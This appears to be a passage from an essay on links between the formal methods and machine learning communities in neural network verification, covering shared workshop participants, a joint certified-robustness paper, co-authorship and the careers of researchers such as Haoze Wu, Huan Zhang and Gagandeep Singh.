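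Such a language would remove many of the mismatches, but machine learning researchers would have to write their training code in it. Outside the competition, few of them have adopted even VNN-LIB, which is far simpler. By a rough sorting, none of the paper's 11 authors publishes mainly in machine learning, so the proposal reflects one community's view of what both need. Cordeiro and colleagues also note that current robust training methods often derive from verification methods, which is some evidence against a complete divide.

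### Two workshops nine days apart

There appears to be no published count of the people who took part in both WFVML and FoMLAS in 2022, but the two programmes make one possible. The count here includes every organiser, invited speaker and author whom ICML lists for WFVML. For FoMLAS, it includes the authors EasyChair lists and the chairs, committee members and invited speakers whom Isac and colleagues name. Each person counts once per workshop.

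This gives 97 names for WFVML and 61 for FoMLAS, with seven people on both lists. The two workshops had no paper in common.

| Person | Role at WFVML 2022 | Role at FoMLAS 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suman Jana | Invited speaker | Invited speaker, committee member |
| Gagandeep Singh | Invited speaker | Author, committee member |
| Clark Barrett | Organiser, author | Author of three papers, committee member |
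| Corina Păsăreanu | Author | Author of three papers, committee member |
| Alessio Lomuscio | Author | Author, committee member |
| Hoang-Dung Tran | Author | Committee member |
| Haoze Wu | Author | Author |

Jana gave a talk titled "Efficient Neural Network Verification using Branch and Bound" at both FoMLAS and the ICML workshop. Of the seven, Jana and Singh publish in both communities but do not work mainly in machine learning, and the other five work mainly in formal methods. Barrett was one of the nine organisers of the ICML workshop, but the organisers who work mainly in machine learning, including Zico Kolter, Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, do not appear on the FoMLAS lists.

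The total depends somewhat on who is counted. Without organisers and committee members, the overlap is six people, out of 91 at WFVML and 54 at FoMLAS. The total rises to ten if the FoMLAS list also includes all the VNN-COMP organisers named in its preface, because Stanley Bak, Changliu Liu and Taylor Johnson were listed at WFVML as speakers or authors. These figures count names on programmes, and some authors probably travelled to neither city.

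Small workshops tend to share few people even within one community, so seven shared names is not necessarily a small overlap. CAV also hosted the Workshop on Numerical Software Verification (NSV) in Haifa that August, and its papers appeared in the same volume as those of FoMLAS. NSV strongly emphasised physical systems with learned components that year. Counted in the same way, it had 37 names, and only one of them, Tran, was also on the FoMLAS list. FoMLAS thus shared a larger part of its list with a machine learning workshop on its own subject than with a formal methods workshop on a neighbouring one. The direction in which people moved between the formal methods and machine learning workshops is better evidence of a divide than the number who did so.

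### A joint paper in detail

Three of the seven, Wu, Păsăreanu and Barrett, co-authored a WFVML poster, *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022). The team wanted to verify that a classifier copes with changes such as fog or a different camera angle. Such changes cannot be described as a range of values for each pixel, so the team used a second network, trained on examples, to define them.

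The nine authors were Barrett and two others at Stanford, five researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, and Păsăreanu at Carnegie Mellon. Roughly speaking, Alexander Robey and Hamed Hassani of Pennsylvania publish mainly in machine learning, while their colleagues Nikolai Matni and George Pappas come from control theory. The paper's citations make it fairly clear what each group contributed. Kolter and Eric Wong had shown how to learn a set of realistic changes from data, and Robey, Hassani and Pappas had trained classifiers to withstand such changes. The Stanford researchers contributed the verifier Marabou, which Wu had helped to develop.

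The second network, called a generator, takes an image x and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered image. The set of images to verify is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

where G is the generator, and μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and spread it has learned for that image. A larger δ admits more unusual changes. Wu and colleagues joined the generator to the classifier and treated the two as one network whose input is z. The verifier then had to show that the class stays the same for every z up to size δ.

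The worked example shows why the choice of set matters. Suppose a change in brightness always shifts both inputs by the same amount z, so the point becomes (0.5 + z, 0.2 + z). The margin is then 0.1 − z, and the network is robust for any change smaller than 0.1. When the two inputs could vary independently, it was robust only up to one thirtieth. A verifier that checks the whole square would reject the network because of inputs that a change in brightness never produces.

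Joining the networks created a technical problem because image generators usually end in a layer of sigmoids, S-shaped curves that squeeze any number into the range from 0 to 1. The generators in the paper had 784 sigmoids for handwritten digits and 3,072 for colour images. A sigmoid has no straight pieces, so a verifier cannot split it into two exact cases as it can with a ReLU. Existing tools enclosed each curve between straight lines but had no good way to continue if the proof failed with those lines.

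Wu and colleagues used counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique from model checking. The verifier starts with loose straight-line bounds. If it finds a counterexample, the method runs the actual network to check whether it is real. If it isn't, the method tightens the bounds just enough to exclude it and tries again.

For a sigmoid whose input lies between 0 and 2, the curve rises from 0.5 to 0.881, and a straight line between those ends is a lower bound. At an input of 1, the line is at 0.690 and the curve is at 0.731. If the verifier's counterexample gives this sigmoid an input of 1 and an output of 0.70, that point is above the line but below the curve, so the counterexample is false. The method then replaces the line with two segments that meet on the curve at 0.731. This rules out the false counterexample, and the bound is still sound because both segments lie below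 the curve. The method adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round and doubles the limit each round, since adding them all at once would slow the verifier down.

The gains varied across benchmarks. Wu and colleagues measured the largest δ they could certify, averaged over 100 images. For sheared digits and their first pair of networks, the initial bounds alone reached 0.104, branch and bound with Marabou reached 0.139, and refinement reached 0.157. The average time rose from 8 seconds to 84, partly because the larger regions were harder to verify. For colour images in fog, refinement improved the result only from 0.273 to 0.287. The gain was much larger on one benchmark of ordinary robustness, where adding refinement to PRIMA, a method from Martin Vechev's group, raised the number of certified images from 57 to 96.

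The most persuasive result for a machine learning researcher is a comparison of training methods. One classifier was trained against simulated attacks and another with invariant risk minimization, which looks for patterns that hold across different sets of data. They were almost equally accurate on sheared digits from the generator, at 79.5% and 78.7%. At δ = 0.1, however, the verifier certified 73.8% of the images it checked for the first classifier and only 37.0% for the second. The highest share, 86.6%, was for Robey, Hassani and Pappas's own training method. Verification showed a difference between the first two classifiers that the accuracy figures did not show, although the classifiers may also be robust on some of the uncertified images.

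Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers were smaller than popular ones and that the guarantee covers only the images the generator produces, which may not match real fog. They suggest that people inspect the generated images and the counterexamples.

Wu and colleagues published the final version in February 2023 at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, a newer venue for work on security and machine learning, rather than at CAV or ICML. The work also reached VNN-COMP, where the Marabou team proposed a benchmark that joins a generator of sheared digits to a classifier. Brix and colleagues list the benchmark for 2023, and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) also includes it. Teams that had never met the Pennsylvania researchers therefore had to handle their kind of specification.

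### Other papers across the divide

Few other papers at the two 2022 workshops mix authors from the two fields so clearly. If a joint paper is one with at least one author who publishes mainly in machine learning and another who works mainly in formal methods, at least two of the 40 papers qualify, both from WFVML. The other is NN4SysBench, by Huan Zhang, Changliu Liu and three colleagues, which qualifies only because control theory, Liu's background, counts as formal methods.

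If the rule is loosened to include researchers from security and language processing, three more FoMLAS papers qualify. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Verena Rieser, then both at Heriot-Watt University, wrote one with five others on the robustness of language-processing networks. Păsăreanu and Bryan Parno wrote the second with Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson, also of Carnegie Mellon, on networks that correct their own outputs. Wu, Barrett, Singh, Nina Narodytska and the security researcher Mahmood Sharif wrote the third, on networks that schedule computing jobs. A shared university explains the first two collaborations more simply than the workshop does.

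NN4SysBench is the clearest case of a joint paper that went from one of these workshops to a major machine learning conference, though it began as a competition benchmark. The enlarged version appeared at NeurIPS in 2024.

The paper on Marabou 2.0, the new version of the verifier, appeared at CAV the same year. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) lists it in its references with 17 authors, including Wu, Teruhiro Tagomori and Barrett but none of the five Pennsylvania researchers from the 2022 paper. The Marabou 2.0 paper brought together several research groups, including those of Barrett, Guy Katz and Komendantskaya, but almost all of the 17 work in formal methods, so it did little to connect that field with machine learning.

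The US National Science Foundation (NSF) lists three awards for *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, so shared funding is another possible origin of the collaboration. NSF also lists Marabou 2.0 and six other publications under one of those awards. Judging by their editors, five of the seven appeared in formal methods or theoretical computer science volumes and one in a machine learning volume. The seven include a SAIV 2024 paper on checking that a compressed network matches the original and a paper on training and verifying certificates for a spacecraft controller. The spacecraft paper combines methods from both communities, but researchers can do that without a co-author from each.

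The machine learning paper in that list gives new bounds for softmax, a function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. These curved bounds are tighter than the straight-line bounds used before. With two classes, softmax is a sigmoid of the margin. In the worked example with ε = 0.03, the margin lies between 0.01 and 0.19, so the probability of class 0 lies between just over 50% and about 55%. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use softmax between their layers, where loose bounds can make the rest of the proof fail. Softmax bounds are a plausible subject for further joint work, because machine learning researchers care about transformers and formal methods researchers need the bounds.

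### Which came first

Most of these collaborations began before WFVML. Wu, Păsăreanu and Barrett co-wrote a 2021 paper on changes such as haze and blur. Robey, Hassani and Pappas had worked together since at least 2020. The preprint on job schedulers dates from March 2022, four months before either workshop met that year.

The collaboration between Stanford and Pennsylvania could owe something to VNN19, held in March 2019. Barrett chaired the symposium, and Pappas was a co-author of Verisig, one of the tools presented there. They might have discussed verification at the event, but Pappas may not have attended, and two senior researchers with neighbouring interests had many other chances to meet. The dates are consistent with the symposium having contributed to the collaboration, but they are not real evidence that it did.

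WFVML's organisers could invite Singh and Jana in 2022 because both had already worked across the two communities. According to Seidlitz (2023), in *Singh Ready to Prove Deep Neural Networks Can Be Safe and Reliable*, Singh began working on neural networks about five years before that article, and by 2019 Singh and Vechev had published together at NeurIPS, ICLR and POPL. Jana published verification papers at a security conference and at NeurIPS in 2018, and was writing with Zhang and Hsieh by 2020.

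The initial bounds that Wu and colleagues used are called DeepPoly/CROWN because Singh's group published them at POPL as DeepPoly and Zhang's group published them at NeurIPS as CROWN. Both methods date from about 2018, before the ICML workshop. If the two groups had talked more, one of them might have saved some effort, but researchers had recognised the similarity without the workshop.

### The missing bibliometric study

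No published study appears to have measured citations or co-authorship between the two communities. The review by Kanav and colleagues comes closest to supplying the data, but it covers only formal verification conferences. Their *Reproduction Package for Submission 'A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks'* (2024) gives the number of papers published at the chosen conferences, the number that matched their keywords, the number rejected after reading the title and abstract, and the number in each technical class. They did not count how many authors came from machine learning or how often the papers cited ICML.

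*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) reviews papers by country, with 56 involving researchers in the United States, 10 in Germany and 9 in the United Kingdom. *Application of AI to formal methods* (2024) reviews work in the opposite direction, which uses machine learning to help with proofs. Finding that literature required a complicated search string.

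A better model from another field is the co-authorship map in *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which is used to find missing links between visualization researchers and machine learning experts. The map has one very large cluster, parts of which are connected through a single researcher, Nan Cao. A similar map for neural network verification would show whether Singh, Jana and a few others connect groups of researchers in the same way.

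Citations may show more overlap between the two fields than author lists do. Wu and colleagues cite 39 papers as existing verification methods. Going by the venues in their reference list, 11 of these appeared at formal methods or programming languages conferences, nine in machine learning venues, three at AAAI, two at security conferences and one in a journal on neural networks. The other 13 are listed as preprints, though several of them, including CROWN, had appeared at machine learning conferences. Wu and colleagues had clearly read both literatures, but that is to be expected in a joint paper. Papers written entirely within one community would be a better test of whether each field cites the other.

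Researchers could settle how divided the formal methods and machine learning communities are by collecting every neural network verification paper from both communities' main conferences since about 2014. They would classify authors by what they had published before their first joint paper, because otherwise someone who started in one community and later worked with the other would count as having always belonged to both. They would then compare the number of joint papers with the number expected by chance. If 60% of authors came from formal methods and 40% from machine learning, and two-author teams formed at random, about 48% of papers would be joint. An actual share of 5% would show a deep divide, and a rising share would show that the divide was closing.

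It is harder to show that workshops caused such a rise. Researchers would need to compare pairs of people who attended the same meeting with similar pairs who did not. FoMLAS 2022 had no rejected authors to use as a comparison group, because its committee accepted every paper. People who declined an invitation to Dagstuhl would be a better group, if the organisers kept their names.

The expected number of collaborations is also small. A seminar with ten machine learning researchers and 31 formal methods researchers would have 310 possible pairs with one member from each field. If one pair in a thousand would have written a paper together within five years without the seminar, the expected number is about 0.3. A seminar that made collaboration five times as likely would raise it to about 1.6, and nobody could distinguish that from chance. The study would have to pool many meetings, including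 those whose organisers never published an attendance list.

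## Careers and hiring

The most lasting effect the workshops could have had is on hiring between formal methods and machine learning, since a researcher who takes a job in the other community can bring new methods into a group for years, long after a joint paper is finished. Such moves are easy to overcount because people who worked in both communities from the start can appear to have moved when judged by a list of affiliations.

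A hire across the divide occurs when someone trained mainly in one community, formal methods or machine learning, takes a post in a group, department or company that belongs to the other. For someone hired as a doctoral student, training means research done before being hired. People whose doctoral group already published in both communities don't count, and neither do summer interns. Most computer science departments include both communities, so university hires are classified by the group they join. New professors usually start a group rather than join one, so few of them can count. This is a weakness of the definition, since many academics hope to become professors.

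### Seven careers

The seven people below all had visible roles in the workshops or the competition.

| Researcher | Training | Later posts | Roles at the meetings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huan Zhang | Machine learning; UCLA doctorate, 2020 | Carnegie Mellon, 2021–23; Illinois from August 2023 | VNN19 author, 2019; VNN-COMP from 2021; WFVML organiser, 2022 and 2023 |
| Gagandeep Singh | Both; ETH Zurich doctorate, 2020 | Illinois, by October 2021 | FoMLAS committee and WFVML speaker, 2022; SAIV committee, 2024 |
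| Haoze Wu | Formal methods; Stanford doctorate, 2024 | Amherst College from autumn 2024 | FoMLAS speaker, 2022; WFVML reviewer, 2023; VNN-COMP organiser, 2024 |
| Krishnamurthy Dvijotham | Optimisation and control; Caltech postdoc | A US national laboratory, 2016–17; DeepMind, 2017–24; ServiceNow; DeepMind again | Dagstuhl, 2018; VNN19 speaker, 2019 |
| Mark Müller | Aerospace engineering, then both; ETH Zurich doctorate, 2021–24 | ETH Zurich postdoc; LogicStar AI | VNN-COMP organiser, 2022; WFVML lead organiser, 2023 |
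| Christopher Brix | Machine translation | Verification group at RWTH Aachen, by summer 2021 | VNN-COMP entrant from 2021; evaluation chair, 2025 |
| Suman Jana | Security; University of Texas doctorate, 2014 | Stanford postdoc, 2014–15; Columbia from 2016 | VNN19 speaker and FoMLAS committee, 2019; FoMLAS and WFVML speaker, 2022 |

Brix comes closest to meeting the definition. The publication list on RWTH Aachen University's *Christopher Brix* page goes back to a 2017 article on machine translation and includes work on language and speech from 2020 and 2021. Brix's first verification paper, on Debona, also dates from 2020, and by the summer of 2021 Brix was teaching a seminar on computer-aided verification in Joost-Pieter Katoen's group. In 2023 Brix joined the α,β-CROWN team while staying in Aachen. The move was partly a return to machine learning, although the competition records alone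 suggest a formal methods researcher joining a machine learning team.

Katoen had co-organised the 2018 Dagstuhl seminar on machine learning and model checking, so in this case a seminar did come before a hire from one field into the other. His interest in machine learning could explain both the seminar and the hire. Brix also seems to have come from elsewhere in the same university, since Brix's GitHub profile includes a copy of a network training program from another Aachen group. The case might not count under a strict definition of a machine learning researcher, because machine translation researchers publish mainly at language conferences, not at ICML or NeurIPS.

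Zhang's move to Illinois is harder to classify. He trained in machine learning. According to *Huan Zhang*, a biography from his time at Carnegie Mellon, Cho-Jui Hsieh supervised his doctorate and Zico Kolter his postdoctoral work. University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Huan Zhang* lists his main post as assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering, and his courses include Machine Learning and Embedded System Verification. The verification course suggests that the department values him partly as a verification researcher, but he leads his own group and did not join a formal methods group.

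Zhang started at Illinois four years after VNN19, two years after his team first won VNN-COMP and a few days after the second WFVML. Those events could have helped him get the job. Singh, who was already at Illinois, had spoken at the first WFVML, which Zhang co-organised. However, their groups had published nearly the same bounding method in about 2018, so Singh would probably have known of Zhang's work without the workshops.

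Singh had worked in both communities since his doctorate. He studied in Zurich under Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev, and his thesis won an award from a programming languages association. Seidlitz (2021), in *Breakthroughs in Automated Formal Reasoning Lead to Gagandeep Singh's Prestigious Dissertation Award*, describes him as a first-year professor in October 2021, before his 2022 workshop roles. *Gagandeep Singh*, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, lists courses on formal software development and on trustworthy AI.

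Müller and Jana came from outside both the formal methods and machine learning communities. Müller studied aerospace engineering in Stuttgart and worked as an aerodynamicist for a Formula One team before joining Vechev's group, according to SRI Lab, the group's website. He is now chief technology officer of LogicStar AI, where he works on AI agents that fix software bugs. Jana was a security researcher. He became an assistant professor at Columbia Engineering in 2016, according to the school's *Suman Jana*, before any of the meetings took place. He came to neural networks through software testing, and his group's paper on DeepXplore, a system for testing them, won a best paper award in 2017. In *Suman Jana*, he says his goal is to reason about programs, networks and AI agents "with the same mathematics".

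Wu's career shows how internships can produce the contacts that workshops are meant to create. His CV (*CV Haoze Wu*) lists a 2020 internship at Carnegie Mellon with Corina Păsăreanu as a mentor, and their first joint paper appeared that year. His mentors at VMware Research in 2021 were Nina Narodytska, Mahmood Sharif and Singh. All three co-authored the paper on job schedulers that he presented at FoMLAS in 2022, so their collaboration began before the workshop.

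Wu's doctoral supervisor was Clark Barrett, and his thesis was about connecting automated reasoning and machine learning. He had already published at NeurIPS in 2019 with Jure Leskovec, a machine learning researcher. His first courses at Amherst were artificial intelligence and introductory computer science. It is hard to count this as one field hiring from the other, because a small college department has to cover all of computer science and doesn't belong to either community.

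Seven careers can show that a route exists, but not how common it is. Even in a random sample, one hire from one field into the other among seven people would give a 95% confidence interval of under 1% to about 58% for the true rate. This sample is also skewed towards people whose names recur in the programmes and who have detailed web pages, kept by themselves or their employers. It would probably miss a formal methods student who attended one workshop and then took a job at a machine learning company. There is also no comparison group of similar researchers who did not attend the workshops.

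### DeepMind after 2018

DeepMind and its parent Google sent three people to the 2018 Dagstuhl seminar, more than any other company: Pushmeet Kohli, Dvijotham and Jonathan Uesato. Kohli had a background in machine learning and computer vision and had spent ten years at Microsoft, according to Caltech's *Pushmeet Kohli*. He established DeepMind's Safe and Reliable AI team (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Pushmeet Kohli*), and Dvijotham co-founded its robust and verified AI team (MATS's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*). These may be the same team.

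Dvijotham could count as a hire from formal methods into machine learning only because control theory was grouped with formal methods when the committees were sorted earlier. He describes his tools as coming mainly from optimisation and control theory, which are not close to automated reasoning. In any case, he joined DeepMind in 2017, the year before he went to Dagstuhl.

Rudy Bunel was an Oxford researcher when he attended the same seminar, and he later joined DeepMind. In *Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham*, Dvijotham lists him among the students he had advised, along with Sumanth Dathathri, Johannes Welbl and David Stutz, who also went on to work at DeepMind. Working with someone at the company explains such a hire better than attending the same week-long seminar in Germany does. Bunel also moved from one machine learning group to another, so he did not cross the divide between formal methods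 and machine learning.

Kohli and Dvijotham have since moved on to other subjects. Kohli is now chief scientist of Google Cloud and leads DeepMind's AI for science unit (Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli*). The unit's systems include AlphaProof, which writes formal mathematical proofs, so he has kept some connection with formal methods. Dvijotham left for the software company ServiceNow, where he founded an AI security research team, and then returned to DeepMind to lead work on secure AI agents. His recent projects include certified defences against data poisoning and attacks that extract parts of commercial language models. DeepMind's early presence at the meetings therefore depended on a few people whose interests later changed. Judging by their careers, it did not create a lasting route into the company for formal methods researchers.

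### VMware Research

VMware sells software for running virtual machines, so it is a less obvious employer of verification researchers. Narodytska, whose background is in automated reasoning, worked in its research group while she co-chaired FoMLAS and, in 2024, SAIV. SAIV listed Singh that year under both Illinois and VMware Research, which describes him as an affiliated researcher (VMware Research's *Gagandeep Singh*). Wu had a second internship there in 2023 and is now an affiliated researcher at Broadcom, VMware's owner, according to UMass Amherst's *Andrew Wu*.

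Here the dates come closest to suggesting that a meeting led to a job. Barrett chaired VNN19 in March 2019, and Narodytska presented a survey there. In September 2020 Barrett's student Wu gave a talk at VMware on verifying job schedulers, and the first internship followed in 2021. But Barrett and Narodytska had other ways to meet, since VMware's Palo Alto offices are close to Stanford and both work on automated reasoning. Even if the symposium helped, it helped a formal methods student find work with a researcher in the same field. The contact with Sharif, who works on security, and with Singh came through the company.

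### Two start-ups and a software library

Alessio Lomuscio, who co-chaired VNN19 with Barrett, launched Safe Intelligence from Imperial College London in 2021. A formal methods researcher by training, he describes in *Alessio Lomuscio* how he moved from a 1999 doctorate in formal epistemic logic, the logic of what agents know, to model checking and then, from 2015, to neural networks. Silverman reports in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* that Lomuscio is chief technology officer and that Steven Willmott, who comes from the AI industry, is chief executive.

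The company's software checks a model against families of changes to its input, such as every lighting condition a sunset could create as an aircraft lands, and can also make the model more robust. Intended uses include lending decisions and autonomous cargo aircraft. A company like this needs people who can prove properties of networks and people who can retrain them, but its founder's background is not evidence of whom it hired.

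LatticeFlow's founders came from both communities. According to LatticeFlow AI, they were Petar Tsankov, Pavol Bielik, Vechev and Andreas Krause, all from ETH Zurich. Krause, a machine learning researcher, had co-organised the first Dagstuhl seminar in 2017. Vechev publishes in both communities, and Bielik's doctorate covered machine learning, symbolic AI and programming languages (RegHorizon's *Pavol Bielik*). LatticeFlow is the strongest example of an organisation that the two communities built together, but Krause and Vechev already worked at the same university, which gave them far more opportunity to meet than a seminar would.

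The competition gave LatticeFlow useful publicity. EU-Startups' *Zurich-based LatticeFlow raises €2.3 million* (2021) says ERAN, the verifier from Vechev's group, won the first global competition for certifying networks in July 2020. That edition had no ranking, so "won" is too strong. The company has since moved towards AI governance, helping clients turn regulations into technical checks. Its team page lists machine learning engineers but nobody with verification in their job title, though titles are a poor guide to what engineers know.

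MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, first offered its customers robustness checks in its R2022b release, according to its *AI Verification Library for Deep Learning Toolbox*. The company doesn't name the people who built the library, so which research community they came from is unknown. Lucas García, its principal product manager for deep learning, has a doctorate in applied mathematics and joined the company in 2008 (TWIML's *Lucas García*), but his part in the library is unclear.

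MathWorks also offers an interface to α,β-CROWN that runs the academic developers' own code. An example in its documentation runs the VNN-COMP benchmark for the ACAS Xu networks, which Guy Katz and colleagues verified in 2017, first with the library and then with α,β-CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues record that CORA and NNV, two verifiers from formal methods groups, already required MATLAB licences. Engineers who use MATLAB can therefore run tools from both communities. MathWorks did not have to hire anyone from the α,β-CROWN team to offer this, though it gave Zhang a research award in 2025.

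### Whether anyone credits a workshop

None of the seven appears to have publicly credited a workshop for a job. Their profiles and personal pages attribute their careers to research, supervisors and awards, as such pages usually do, so the lack of any mention of workshops is only weak evidence that the workshops had no effect.

The competition appears as a credential more often than the workshops do. Illinois lists Zhang's VNN-COMP wins among his honours, Wu includes a second place under awards, and Jana mentions five consecutive wins. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds Zhang's work, introduces him partly through his 2021 and 2022 victories in its *Community Perspective* interview with him. A hiring committee that doesn't know the subject can understand a competition win more easily than a workshop talk. A win could therefore plausibly help a researcher get a job, though academics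 list almost every prize they win.

Job advertisements might show whether employers want people trained in both fields. The nearest example is Gagandeep Singh's note for prospective doctoral students (*Gagandeep Singh*), in which he describes his group as combining formal logic, machine learning and systems research. He wanted at least one student to start in autumn 2026 and said he preferred applicants interested in AI together with the social sciences and policy, but he did not mention any workshop.
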